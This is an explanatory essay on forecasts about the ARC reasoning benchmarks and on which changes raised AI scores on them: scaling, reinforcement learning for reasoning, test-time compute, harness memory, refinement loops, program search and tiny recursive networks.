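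Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that an image model would draw at least three of five difficult prompts correctly by June 2025 (Alexander 2025, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*). Vitor thought that getting image generators to follow complex descriptions was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a fully general AI. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could not reliably draw a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it. That task requires binding, or keeping track of which property belongs to which object. ARC puzzles also require this.

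The bet took nearly the full three years to settle. Alexander claimed victory in September 2022 with images from Google's Imagen, but an independent judge rejected them. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney fell short in January 2024. Around the end of that year, the post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* reported that Imagen 3 got four of the five prompts right. ChatGPT 4o settled the bet in June 2025. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the specifics of the win but disputed that AI had mastered compositionality, the building of wholes from parts.

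Alexander's disagreement with Marcus was about general intelligence. In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave probabilities for five statements. Marcus replied with his own in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*

| Statement | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model appears that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | Agreed |
| Before 2030, a language model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Too vague to judge |
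| The first widely accepted AGI descends from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | "Descendant" is too loose |
| It also does so without people deliberately adding symbolic systems | 66% | 20% |
| It also needs no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | 10% |

Marcus accepted the last two as bets, and both are still open. His two percentages in the table follow from his estimates of an 80% chance that symbol manipulation is needed and a 90% chance that some paradigm shift is needed.

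Alexander reasoned that GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion, while a human brain might have the equivalent of a hundred trillion (a figure he called irresponsible). If GPT-2 solved 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 solved 40%, he saw no reason a later model should not solve them all. The scaling law does not directly support this extrapolation, because it predicts the loss, not the share of problems solved.

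### The step from lower loss to new skills

The law predicts how much the loss will fall but not which errors will disappear. In Gwern's own example, always matching "she" to a woman's name, instead of guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. At a loss of 1 bit, ten times the parameters would lower it by 0.16 bits, at least eight times as much. A larger model could achieve that reduction by learning pronouns, logic and cause and effect, or by learning more names, dates and set phrases.

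In 2024, Chollet thought that language models mostly learn the second kind of thing. In an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, he described a language model as an "interpolative memory" that stores a large bank of solution templates and retrieves the nearest one. Enlarging the bank makes the model skilled at more tasks but no better at making a template it lacks. He gave the example of the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. A model that had learned the general method could handle any shift, but models of the time failed with a shift of nine even though they could handle three and five, which are common online.

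Patel answered that people also need years of drill before they can do algebra, and that nobody calls that memorising. He also pointed to Google's Gemini 1.5, which learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a grammar book and dictionary in its prompt. Chollet thought the model had reused a template from its vast training data.

Chollet agreed with Patel that a model with limited capacity has to compress what it learns, that compression produces some generalization, and that larger models learn new patterns from fewer examples. Patel asked why this should stop short of human-level flexibility. Chollet answered that a neural network is a smooth curve fitted to data and can only generalize to cases near that data. For anything further away, he thought, a system has to search for a new program.

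The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* took a middle position, arguing that most of the advance had come with the smallest of the new models and that scale mainly made their existing abilities more reliable.

Scores up to 2024 favoured those who doubted that scaling would solve ARC. If the 10,000-fold growth after 2020 was entirely in training compute, the 2020 scaling law implies that loss fell by about 37%. Yet most base models still scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-1.

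A low score is weak evidence of a permanent limit, though. Patel observed that on other benchmarks the success rate had risen slowly from one in a thousand to one in a hundred to one in ten, and then risen sharply. Steady improvement on individual steps can produce this pattern. If a puzzle takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of such puzzles. At 95% per step it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%.

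### What the sceptics predicted

When Chollet introduced ARC in 2019, he wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, appeared able to tackle it. He was judging the methods of the time and did not predict when ARC would be solved.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy, expressed doubt but gave no probability in *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, which she wrote shortly before GPT-4 came out in 2023. She had described one puzzle in English to GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and neither solved it. She allowed that larger models might do better, and that models able to process images might eventually solve such puzzles, but wrote, "I remain skeptical".

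Chollet's statements in the June 2024 interview are the most precise. Patel raised the possibility that the largest model a year later would reach 80% on ARC. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would do it, but did not rule it out. If one did, he said, it would be necessary to look at how. A developer could generate millions of ARC-like puzzles and train a model on so many that some overlapped with the test, which he regarded as cheating. If a model reached 80% without any training that tried to anticipate the test, he said, AI would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI.

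He also predicted that the winning design would be an outer program that searches through candidate programs, guided by neural networks that suggest promising ones. He expected the search to be the hard part.

Knoop, Chollet's partner in the ARC Prize, did not expect anyone to win the main award that year and thought ARC would take years to solve.

The optimists whose views Patel relayed had already moved away from the pure scaling hypothesis and agreed that larger models alone would not be enough. They expected developers to add test-time compute and reinforcement learning within a couple of years. They called this step relatively straightforward, while Chollet thought it was the whole problem.

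Many experts still doubted scaling after the first high ARC scores. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* quotes a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which surveyed 475 experts. On a question much broader than ARC, 76% of those who answered thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

### Greenblatt's result with GPT-4o

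The interview prompted an immediate test. Patel mentioned that two friends, Ryan Greenblatt and a colleague, had stayed up the night before and gotten Claude Opus to solve 25% of the public puzzles. They gave the model worked examples with the reasoning explained and had it write a Python program for each puzzle instead of filling in the grid directly.

Within days Greenblatt reached about 50% on public puzzles with GPT-4o by sampling many programs and keeping those that reproduced the examples. ARC Prize later recorded somewhat lower scores for the method.

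Both sides could claim this result as support. GPT-4o was an ordinary commercial model without special training for ARC, so it had more ability than its direct answers showed. But the gain came from a neural network guiding a search through programs, much as Chollet had recommended. He had also told Patel that using a code interpreter was legitimate.

### Forecasts about ARC-AGI-3

After GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, Alberto remarked that extending the line on the chart would lead anyone to expect the benchmark to be saturated by the end of the year. Another rise as steep as the last one would have taken the score past 100% by October. Alberto offered the extrapolation with some irony, and still thought AGI was far off. GPT-5.6 usually understood how a game worked but failed to carry out long plans, so he thought that getting to 50% would take better scaffolding around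 the model, not more intelligence.

Before the launch, the benchmark's designers expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people. ARC Prize maintains that this is still true of systems that try moves by brute force.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Who | When | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern | 2020 | Ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour (no ARC date) | Base models reached at most about 14% on ARC-AGI-1 by 2024; reasoning models later passed 90% |
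| Alexander | June 2022 | Image models will draw three of five complex prompts by June 2025 | Right, in the final month |
| Marcus | June 2022 | 90% that AGI needs a paradigm shift, 80% that it needs symbol manipulation | Open |
| Mitchell | Early 2023 | Sceptical that larger or multimodal models will eventually solve ARC | Wrong; a model passed 85% in December 2024 |
| Chollet | June 2024 | Sceptical that a language model will reach 80% within a year | Wrong if the o3 preview counts (87.5% after six months); no model on public sale did it in time |
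| Chollet | June 2024 | The solution will be a program search that neural networks guide | The first system past 85% was a reasoning language model |
| Knoop | June 2024 | No main award in 2024; ARC will take years | Right about the competition, where the best 2024 entry scored 55.5%; wrong about commercial models |
| Optimists quoted by Patel | June 2024 | Developers will add reinforcement learning and test-time compute within a couple of years | Right; o1 and o3 appeared that year |
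| Chollet and colleagues | Late 2024 | Greenblatt's method will reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle | o3 passed 85% by a different route |
| Alberto | July 2026 | On trend, ARC-AGI-3 saturates by the end of the year | Right with the provider adapter (99.9% in September); the best standard score was 81.2% in November |
| ARC Prize | Before March 2026 | Efficiency in actions will keep separating people from AI | Wrong by September with the adapter, where GPT-6 Astra beat the median player on 96% of levels |

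Alexander predicted the date correctly but was wrong about how the errors would be fixed. He had imagined that DALL-E 3 would be much bigger than its predecessor but otherwise basically the same, and that it would fix them, but it failed the test. His more casual guess that a few months of research would be enough was also far too short.

Chollet was right that more pretraining alone would not solve ARC, but he overestimated how long it would take to build the missing part, a system that reasons on the spot. He had called this the "very hard and unobvious part", and OpenAI had a version of it within six months.

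Knoop's forecast was right under the competition's limits on compute and internet access, where ARC did take years. No entry passed 85% until the 2026 competition, and that was on the second version of ARC. The forecast was wrong for the o3 preview, which faced no such limits.

Alberto was right about the timing, but scaffolding was only part of the cause. GPT-6 Astra also scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol when both used the same standard harness, so the model itself had improved a great deal.

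## Which changes raised the scores of large models

Between GPT-3 and GPT-6.2, developers changed the size of their models, the training data, the training method, the amount of reasoning per puzzle and the software around the model. They usually changed several of these at once, so a new model's score rarely shows which change mattered. The best evidence about causes comes from a few pairs of systems that differ in only one or two respects. Judging by these pairs, most of the improvement on ARC-AGI-1 came from reinforcement learning and the long reasoning that it makes useful. On ARC-AGI-3, stronger models and better memory between moves both raised scores substantially.

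### Larger base models

In a talk in mid-2025, Chollet estimated that developers had scaled up base models about 50,000-fold since 2019, and that this had raised their score on ARC-AGI-1 from 0% to roughly 10%.

The growth figure holds if the count starts with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Outside estimates put GPT-2's training compute at about 2 × 10^21 arithmetic operations and that of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest base model in early 2025, above 10^26, a ratio of at least 50,000. Compute grew only a few hundred-fold from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 operations, to GPT-4.5. Similarly, the 10,000-fold growth that Chollet and colleagues reported for 2020 to early 2024 fits the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 but not the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

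The scores hold up too. On the semi-private puzzles, ARC Prize measured about 5% for GPT-4o and about 10% for GPT-4.5.

GPT-3 scored close to zero, so a few hundred times more training compute seems to have raised scores by about ten percentage points. If each further tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points, reaching 85% would take about 19 of them. Success rates seldom follow straight lines, as Patel had pointed out to Chollet, so this estimate doesn't prove that larger base models would have stayed near 10%. But base models were still near 10% when models with other training had passed 50%.

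### Training a model to reason

Reinforcement learning for reasoning works roughly as follows.

1. The developer takes a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check.
2. The model attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt is a chain of thought followed by an answer, and the attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
3. A program checks each answer and assigns a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
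4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the successful attempts become more probable and the failed ones less probable.
5. The developer repeats this over many problems.

In its simplest form, the fourth step follows this rule:

```
push on an attempt = its reward − average reward of all attempts
```

If the model makes eight attempts and two succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets a push of +0.75 and each failed one a push of −0.25. If all eight fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes.

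OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers GPT-4 the first model that could use a chain of thought productively, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the first results to convince the company it could scale this kind of training came in mid-2023. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

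On a new puzzle, the trained model writes its chain of thought before the grid. On the example puzzle, a base model must choose a colour for the first cell almost immediately. A reasoning model can write down "leftmost", find that the yellow bar in the third pair keeps its colour, and try "largest" instead. ARC Prize found this kind of self-correction in real transcripts. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its solution might break one of the puzzle's constraints, then looked for another arrangement.

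In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on the same pretrained network as DeepSeek's chat model V3. ARC Prize measured 7.3% for V3 and 15.8% for R1 on ARC-AGI-1. Pretraining can't explain the difference, because the two models had the same pretraining.

OpenAI's models show a much larger effect, although the comparison is less direct. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared several models' pretraining loss with an index of their general capability. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it shows how good a model was before that stage. The figures in the second and third columns below come from IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, and the ARC scores come from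 ARC Prize.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | about 5% |
| o1 (medium effort) | about 0.904 | 142.5 | about 31% |
| o3 (public release, medium effort) | 0.902 | 149 | about 53% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | about 10% |

In OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted computer code almost equally well, yet o3 solved about ten times as many ARC puzzles as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted code better than any of them but solved about a fifth as many puzzles as o3. The similar losses don't prove that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share one pretrained network, and OpenAI didn't measure loss on the puzzles. But for a hidden difference in pretraining to explain o3's higher score, it would have to improve ARC results enormously while leaving code prediction almost unchanged.

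GPT-5 is further evidence that size is not the main cause. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI scaled up the later training stages on a smaller model. GPT-5 scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1.

Reasoning training has also been linked to faster progress beyond ARC. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024 on its index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of progress and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three, which it attributes to reasoning models.

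### More computation per puzzle

The effects of reasoning training and test-time compute are hard to separate, because the training makes long reasoning useful. Running one model with different amounts of reasoning at least holds the weights fixed. ARC Prize did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with an optional reasoning mode. The model scored 13.6% on ARC-AGI-1 with reasoning off, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14%. With a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens, it scored 28.6%.

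ARC Prize's December 2024 test of the o3 preview went much further. OpenAI ran the same model at two settings on the 100 semi-private puzzles.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | about 330,000 | about 57 million |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $20 to $26 | about $4,500 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

OpenAI never sold the preview, so the costs are estimates. ARC Prize first estimated that the smaller setting cost about $20 a puzzle, but the later estimate for the larger setting implies that the smaller one cost about $26.

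Attempts averaged about 55,000 tokens at both settings. The larger setting used about 172 times the compute because it made that many more attempts, and it cut the failure rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. If the trend between the two settings is regular, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a quarter of the remaining failures, which is a poor return at these prices. The 75.7% score at the smaller setting was more remarkable, since the o1 model had reached only about 35% at its highest effort, with roughly 22,000 tokens per puzzle.

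Chollet proposed, alongside the scores, that o3 searches through possible chains of thought much as a program search tries programs. He described each chain as a program in ordinary language, and thought a second model probably judges which chains look promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. He concluded that extra compute could not have taken GPT-4 to such scores, and that progress had needed a new idea.

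Chollet was inferring the design from outside OpenAI. Nat McAleese, a researcher there, described o1 as just a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as the result of scaling up that training further. If McAleese was right, OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4o and o1, then improved on o1 largely by scaling up reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

In both accounts, each attempt became far more effective. Greenblatt's method would have needed an estimated 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, while the preview passed that score with 1,024 attempts. However, each of those attempts was much longer than a short program, and OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles.

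### Proposing, checking and revising

A refinement loop is software that prompts a model for a solution, tests it, reports the errors and prompts for a better one. This method suits the first two versions of ARC because each puzzle includes worked examples that a correct rule must reproduce, so the software can test a solution against them.

On the example puzzle, the model might first write a short program that turns the leftmost shape red. The software runs it on the three example inputs. The first two outputs match, but in the third the program has turned the yellow bar red instead of the green block. The software sends these errors back, the model replaces "leftmost" with "largest", and the new program passes all three pairs. The software then runs it on the test grid. This loop can still accept a wrong program, as it would have done here with "leftmost" if there had been only the first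 two pairs.

Some developers keep many candidate solutions at once and build new ones from the best. Chollet and colleagues describe two such entries to the 2025 competition. J. Berman's entry evolves solutions written in English, and E. Pang's evolves Python programs and saves useful pieces in a library for later puzzles.

Poetiq's loop, built on Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, 23 points more than Gemini 3 Pro alone, at about 38 times the cost. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on its own, but the difference from Poetiq's score reflects both the loop and the change of model. Poetiq reported a similar score when it put the same loop around Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle, so the gain was not specific to Gemini.

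It is unclear how much of the gain came from the checking and how much from the extra compute, because ARC Prize did not test Gemini 3 Pro with 38 times the compute and no loop. Gemini 3 Deep Think is a partial substitute for that test. It scored 84.6% two months later without an outside loop, for less than half of Poetiq's price. Google may have moved such a loop inside its product, as ARC Prize had expected developers to do, but it may also have improved the model.

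ARC-AGI-3 has no worked examples, but a model can predict what a move will do and compare the prediction with the next screen. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness that let the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one for moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on screen. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

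### Memory between moves

The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 discards a model's reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes the model wrote. In a game version of the example puzzle, a model might work out that clicking changes colours and that turning the blue block red did not end the level. If it does not write this down, it has to work it out again on the next move.

OpenAI's two settings change how much the model keeps from earlier moves. "Retained reasoning" passes the earlier chain of thought on to the next move. "Compaction" summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of cutting it off, as the official harness did.

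They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, so memory was worth about 25 points to this model.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses on the same 55 semi-private games at each of six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
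| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The adapter raised the score and lowered the cost at every level. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. Longer reasoning and refinement loops raise scores by using more computation, whereas memory reduced computation by avoiding repeated work.

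The adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even in the row for no extended reasoning. This is puzzling because a model that writes no chain of thought should have little reasoning to preserve. The likely cause is that the adapter also keeps earlier screens, moves and remarks, in full or in summary.

Memory does not explain everything, because Astra also far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard harness (62.7% against 7.8%).

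OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which harness measures the model fairly. OpenAI argued that every benchmark measures a model together with its technical setup. It also objected that the official harness used an older interface to its models that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without developer-specific features makes models comparable.

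According to The Decoder, Chollet ruled out only software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, though he acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates a parity problem. ARC Prize still reports the standard score because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. Human players remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, and ARC Prize gave them no scratch pad. The standard harness tests whether a model can keep everything important in written notes, which the human players never had to do. But the standard harness has an advantage for comparing different companies' models, because each developer's adapter differs.

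### Model size within one family

Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but IT之家's report of Kaplan's figures lists four Claude models in order of increasing pretraining scale: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. ARC Prize reports these scores for them.

| Model | Release (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 (harness not labelled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
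| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 98.5% | 93.3% | — |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

The larger models scored higher on ARC-AGI-2, although the gap between Opus and Fable is less than one puzzle. The differences on ARC-AGI-3 look much greater, but their size depends on the harness. Fable's 97.7% is presumably an adapter score. If Sonnet's 72.4% also came from an adapter, Fable leads by 25 points. If it came from the standard harness, where Fable scored 81.2%, the lead is only 9 points. Haiku is far behind in either case.

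A game requires many correct decisions in a row, so small differences in reliability add up. This may be why the small model fell so far behind in games.

In other model families, the larger model doesn't always score higher. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling and, two weeks later, Inkling Small. The small model scored higher on both ARC-AGI-1 (84.0% against 79.5%) and ARC-AGI-2 (40.1% against 36.5%). DeepSeek's V4 Pro and its cheaper V4 Flash scored almost the same on ARC-AGI-2, at 61.3% and 61.4%. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four Claude models, beat the 37.6% that Opus 4.5 had scored ten months earlier.

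A larger model usually scores higher than a smaller one of the same generation, but a few months of better training can outweigh the difference in size. Even the Claude comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because Anthropic may also have given the larger models more reinforcement learning.

### Pretraining in 2026

Reasoning training explains the score gains up to late 2025 better than those in 2026. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, under the name "log-perplexity". In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that all developers should publish this number and agree on limits based on it. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91, so GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%.

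*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits separate lines to the two parts of the loss curve. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that pretraining hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from below 10% to 90.5%, and its best on ARC-AGI-2 reached 54.2%. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training stages and the move to reasoning models.

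Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose while pretraining loss was falling steeply. GPT-5.5, with a loss close to GPT-4.5's, scored 0.43% in May 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. Its loss was probably near 0.82, because Microsoft described its own model, with a loss of 0.819, as in the same range. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored much higher. Better pretraining may well have helped with the games, which would partly vindicate those who expected this. The dates alone cannot confirm it, because OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning and the tools around its models.

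The loss curve also has weaknesses. OpenAI computed it on a small held-out sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted some points. Anthropic's curve is only a rough check because the two companies measure loss on different data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's caution that only the shapes of the curves are comparable. In Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, while their capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

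### Training compute and better algorithms

Better data, network designs and training procedures can reduce loss without a larger model or training run. OpenAI attributes its 2026 gains mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, without saying how much each contributed. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two contributions, but OpenAI has not published one.

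Kaplan, of Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Some of those models advanced the frontier. All seven Claude models that ARC Prize has listed since June scored at least 89% on ARC-AGI-1. Some of them probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which scored about 10%.

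*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability with a sixth of the compute after one year. According to Epoch AI, analysts make such estimates by measuring models on a common capability scale, using training compute data to calculate how much of the improvement added compute explains, and crediting the rest to better software. That remainder includes better training data and reinforcement learning as well as new algorithms. The estimate covers many benchmarks, not ARC in particular.

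Compute and algorithms also depend on each other. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. In Davidson's invented example, a network design saves 10% at a small scale but makes training four times as efficient at a large one. Crediting such a gain to the algorithm alone or the scale alone would be arbitrary.

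### What the developers have not published

No published comparison varies the size of a frontier model while keeping its data and training the same. The leading American companies do not disclose how many parameters their models have, what text they trained on or how much reinforcement learning they used. They also do not disclose how many ARC-like puzzles they trained on, so outsiders cannot tell whether higher scores came from general reasoning training or from practice on similar puzzles.

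OpenAI has published no ARC score for a model that combines GPT-4.5's pretraining, which was better than o3's, with o3's reasoning training. A score far above o3's would have shown that pretraining and reinforcement learning strengthen each other, while a score close to o3's would have suggested that the extra pretraining added little. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5 because competitors left it little time and because scaling reinforcement learning takes repeated experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model.

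## Small networks and symbolic programs on the same puzzles

Outsiders cannot change the size of a frontier model to test the effect on its ARC score, but they can build very small systems. Some researchers have trained networks with as few as 76,000 parameters, and others have written programs with no network. The best of these systems solve most of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but nearly all of them do much worse on ARC-AGI-2. Researchers designed all of these systems with ARC in mind.

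### Program search in the 2020 contest

Kaggle ran the first ARC contest in 2020. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", won by solving about 20% of the 100 private puzzles in what is now called ARC-AGI-1. Wind's entry used program search, a method that tries many short programs and keeps those that reproduce the examples.

Wind first wrote 142 simple grid operations by hand. Some cut a grid into separate shapes, and others pick the largest shape, recolour it, or mirror or crop the grid. For each puzzle, the software then did the following:

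1. It applied every operation to the input grids of all the examples.
2. It applied the operations again to the results, up to four deep, and stored identical results only once.
3. It laid some of the resulting grids over one another to match the example outputs as closely as possible.
4. It applied the best combinations to the test input and submitted up to three answers.

For the example puzzle, a program of this type would cut the grid into shapes, pick the largest, recolour it red and lay it over the original grid.

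The method's weakness is that the number of possible programs grows quickly with their length. With 142 operations, there are about 407 million sequences of four operations and about 58 billion sequences of five. Storing identical results only once helps, because many sequences do the same thing, but the growth remains exponential. The research review *ARC-AGI 2025* argues more generally that if every puzzle's rule can be captured by some program, a system that tries enough programs should eventually solve ARC, but it would be extremely inefficient.

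By 2023 the best contest score on the private set had risen only to 30%, which two teams shared, according to ARC Prize. One of them, MindsAI, was an early user of the method that produced the top scores in 2024 and 2025.

### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training adjusts a network's weights using the examples from the puzzle it is about to solve. ARC Prize describes this as recombining the knowledge stored in a language model into a new model for one task. The network then predicts the output grid instead of writing a program.

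With the example puzzle, the procedure would go like this:

1. Before the contest, the team trains a language model on many ARC-style puzzles written as text, so that it can produce grids.
2. The software turns the new puzzle's examples into exercises. It shows the network two of the three pairs and hides the output of the remaining one. Three pairs give three exercises.
3. The software makes variants by rotating, mirroring and recolouring all the grids of an exercise in the same way. There are eight ways to turn or flip a grid, which gives 24 exercises, and swapping colours gives thousands more.
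4. It trains the network briefly on these exercises. To save memory, it usually trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.
5. The adapted network predicts the output for the test grid. For the next puzzle, the software starts again from the original weights.

The most useful exercise here hides the third output. The first two pairs fit both "leftmost" and "largest", so the network may turn the yellow bar red. Training on that error pushes the weights towards "largest".

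The ARChitects won the 2024 ARC Prize with a system built from an 8-billion-parameter language model, which scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. MindsAI scored 55.5% but was ineligible because it did not publish its code.

The ARChitects also improved how the network's answers were generated and chosen. A language model usually writes one output, but their software followed every possible continuation and dropped a branch once its total probability fell below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, for example, at most ten complete grids can survive, because the probabilities of all possible grids add up to 100%.

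The software then rotated or recoloured the puzzle, computed the network's probability for each surviving grid in each version, and multiplied each grid's probabilities together. A correct rule should work whichever way up the puzzle is, but a lucky guess often won't. Suppose one grid has a probability of 50% in the original puzzle but 1% in the rotated one, while another has 30% in both. The products are 0.5% and 9%, so the second grid ranks higher.

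### NVARC and synthetic puzzles

NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with a score of 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Its main network had 4 billion parameters, half as many as the ARChitects' model, and also used test-time training.

Most of the difference was in the training data. NVIDIA explains that the contest's time limit left no room for long chains of thought, so the team did the difficult reasoning in the months before the contest. Stronger open models helped compose new ARC-style puzzles in stages, and the small network was trained on those puzzles. The training set had 3.26 million examples, including rotated and recoloured variants. Part of the small network's skill therefore came from larger ones, and the score took more computation than the network's size suggests. During the contest, the system cost about 20 cents per puzzle.

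Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, later ran the released version of NVARC's network repeatedly on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It averaged 28.96%, with a standard deviation of about two points between runs of the same setup.

They also tested whether more synthetic puzzles would help. They generated 12,000 rules from a small programming language, checked that no two behaved identically, and made 95,993 puzzles from them. They required that 12 "shortcut" programs, such as one that copies an example output, fail on each puzzle, and that its examples rule out the most similar competing rules. Training on these puzzles did not help, but training on 1,920 real ARC records did, and together with better scheduling it raised the average to 33.06%.

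The synthetic puzzles differed from real ones in several ways. For example, the output grid had the same shape as the input in about 10% of the synthetic pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. The result suggests that a large number of distinct rules can't replace puzzles that resemble the test, though it doesn't show that synthetic data is useless.

### Very small networks

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau has 7 million parameters, about 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3. It scored about 45% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and about 8% on those of ARC-AGI-2.

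TRM starts with a rough answer and improves it by running the same small network many times. It works with the puzzle, its current answer and a scratch state, a set of numbers that doesn't have to form a grid. The network first updates the scratch state several times, using all three. It then updates the answer from the scratch state and the previous answer. This cycle repeats up to 16 times. During training, the answer is compared with the correct grid after each cycle, so the network learns to repair flawed answers as well as produce good ones.

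On the example puzzle, TRM might turn the yellow bar red in an early answer, then could undo this in a later cycle. A language model that writes a grid cell by cell cannot change a cell it has already written. TRM replaces size with test-time compute by reusing a few weights to compute more deeply, much as a reasoning model reuses its weights for every token in a chain of thought.

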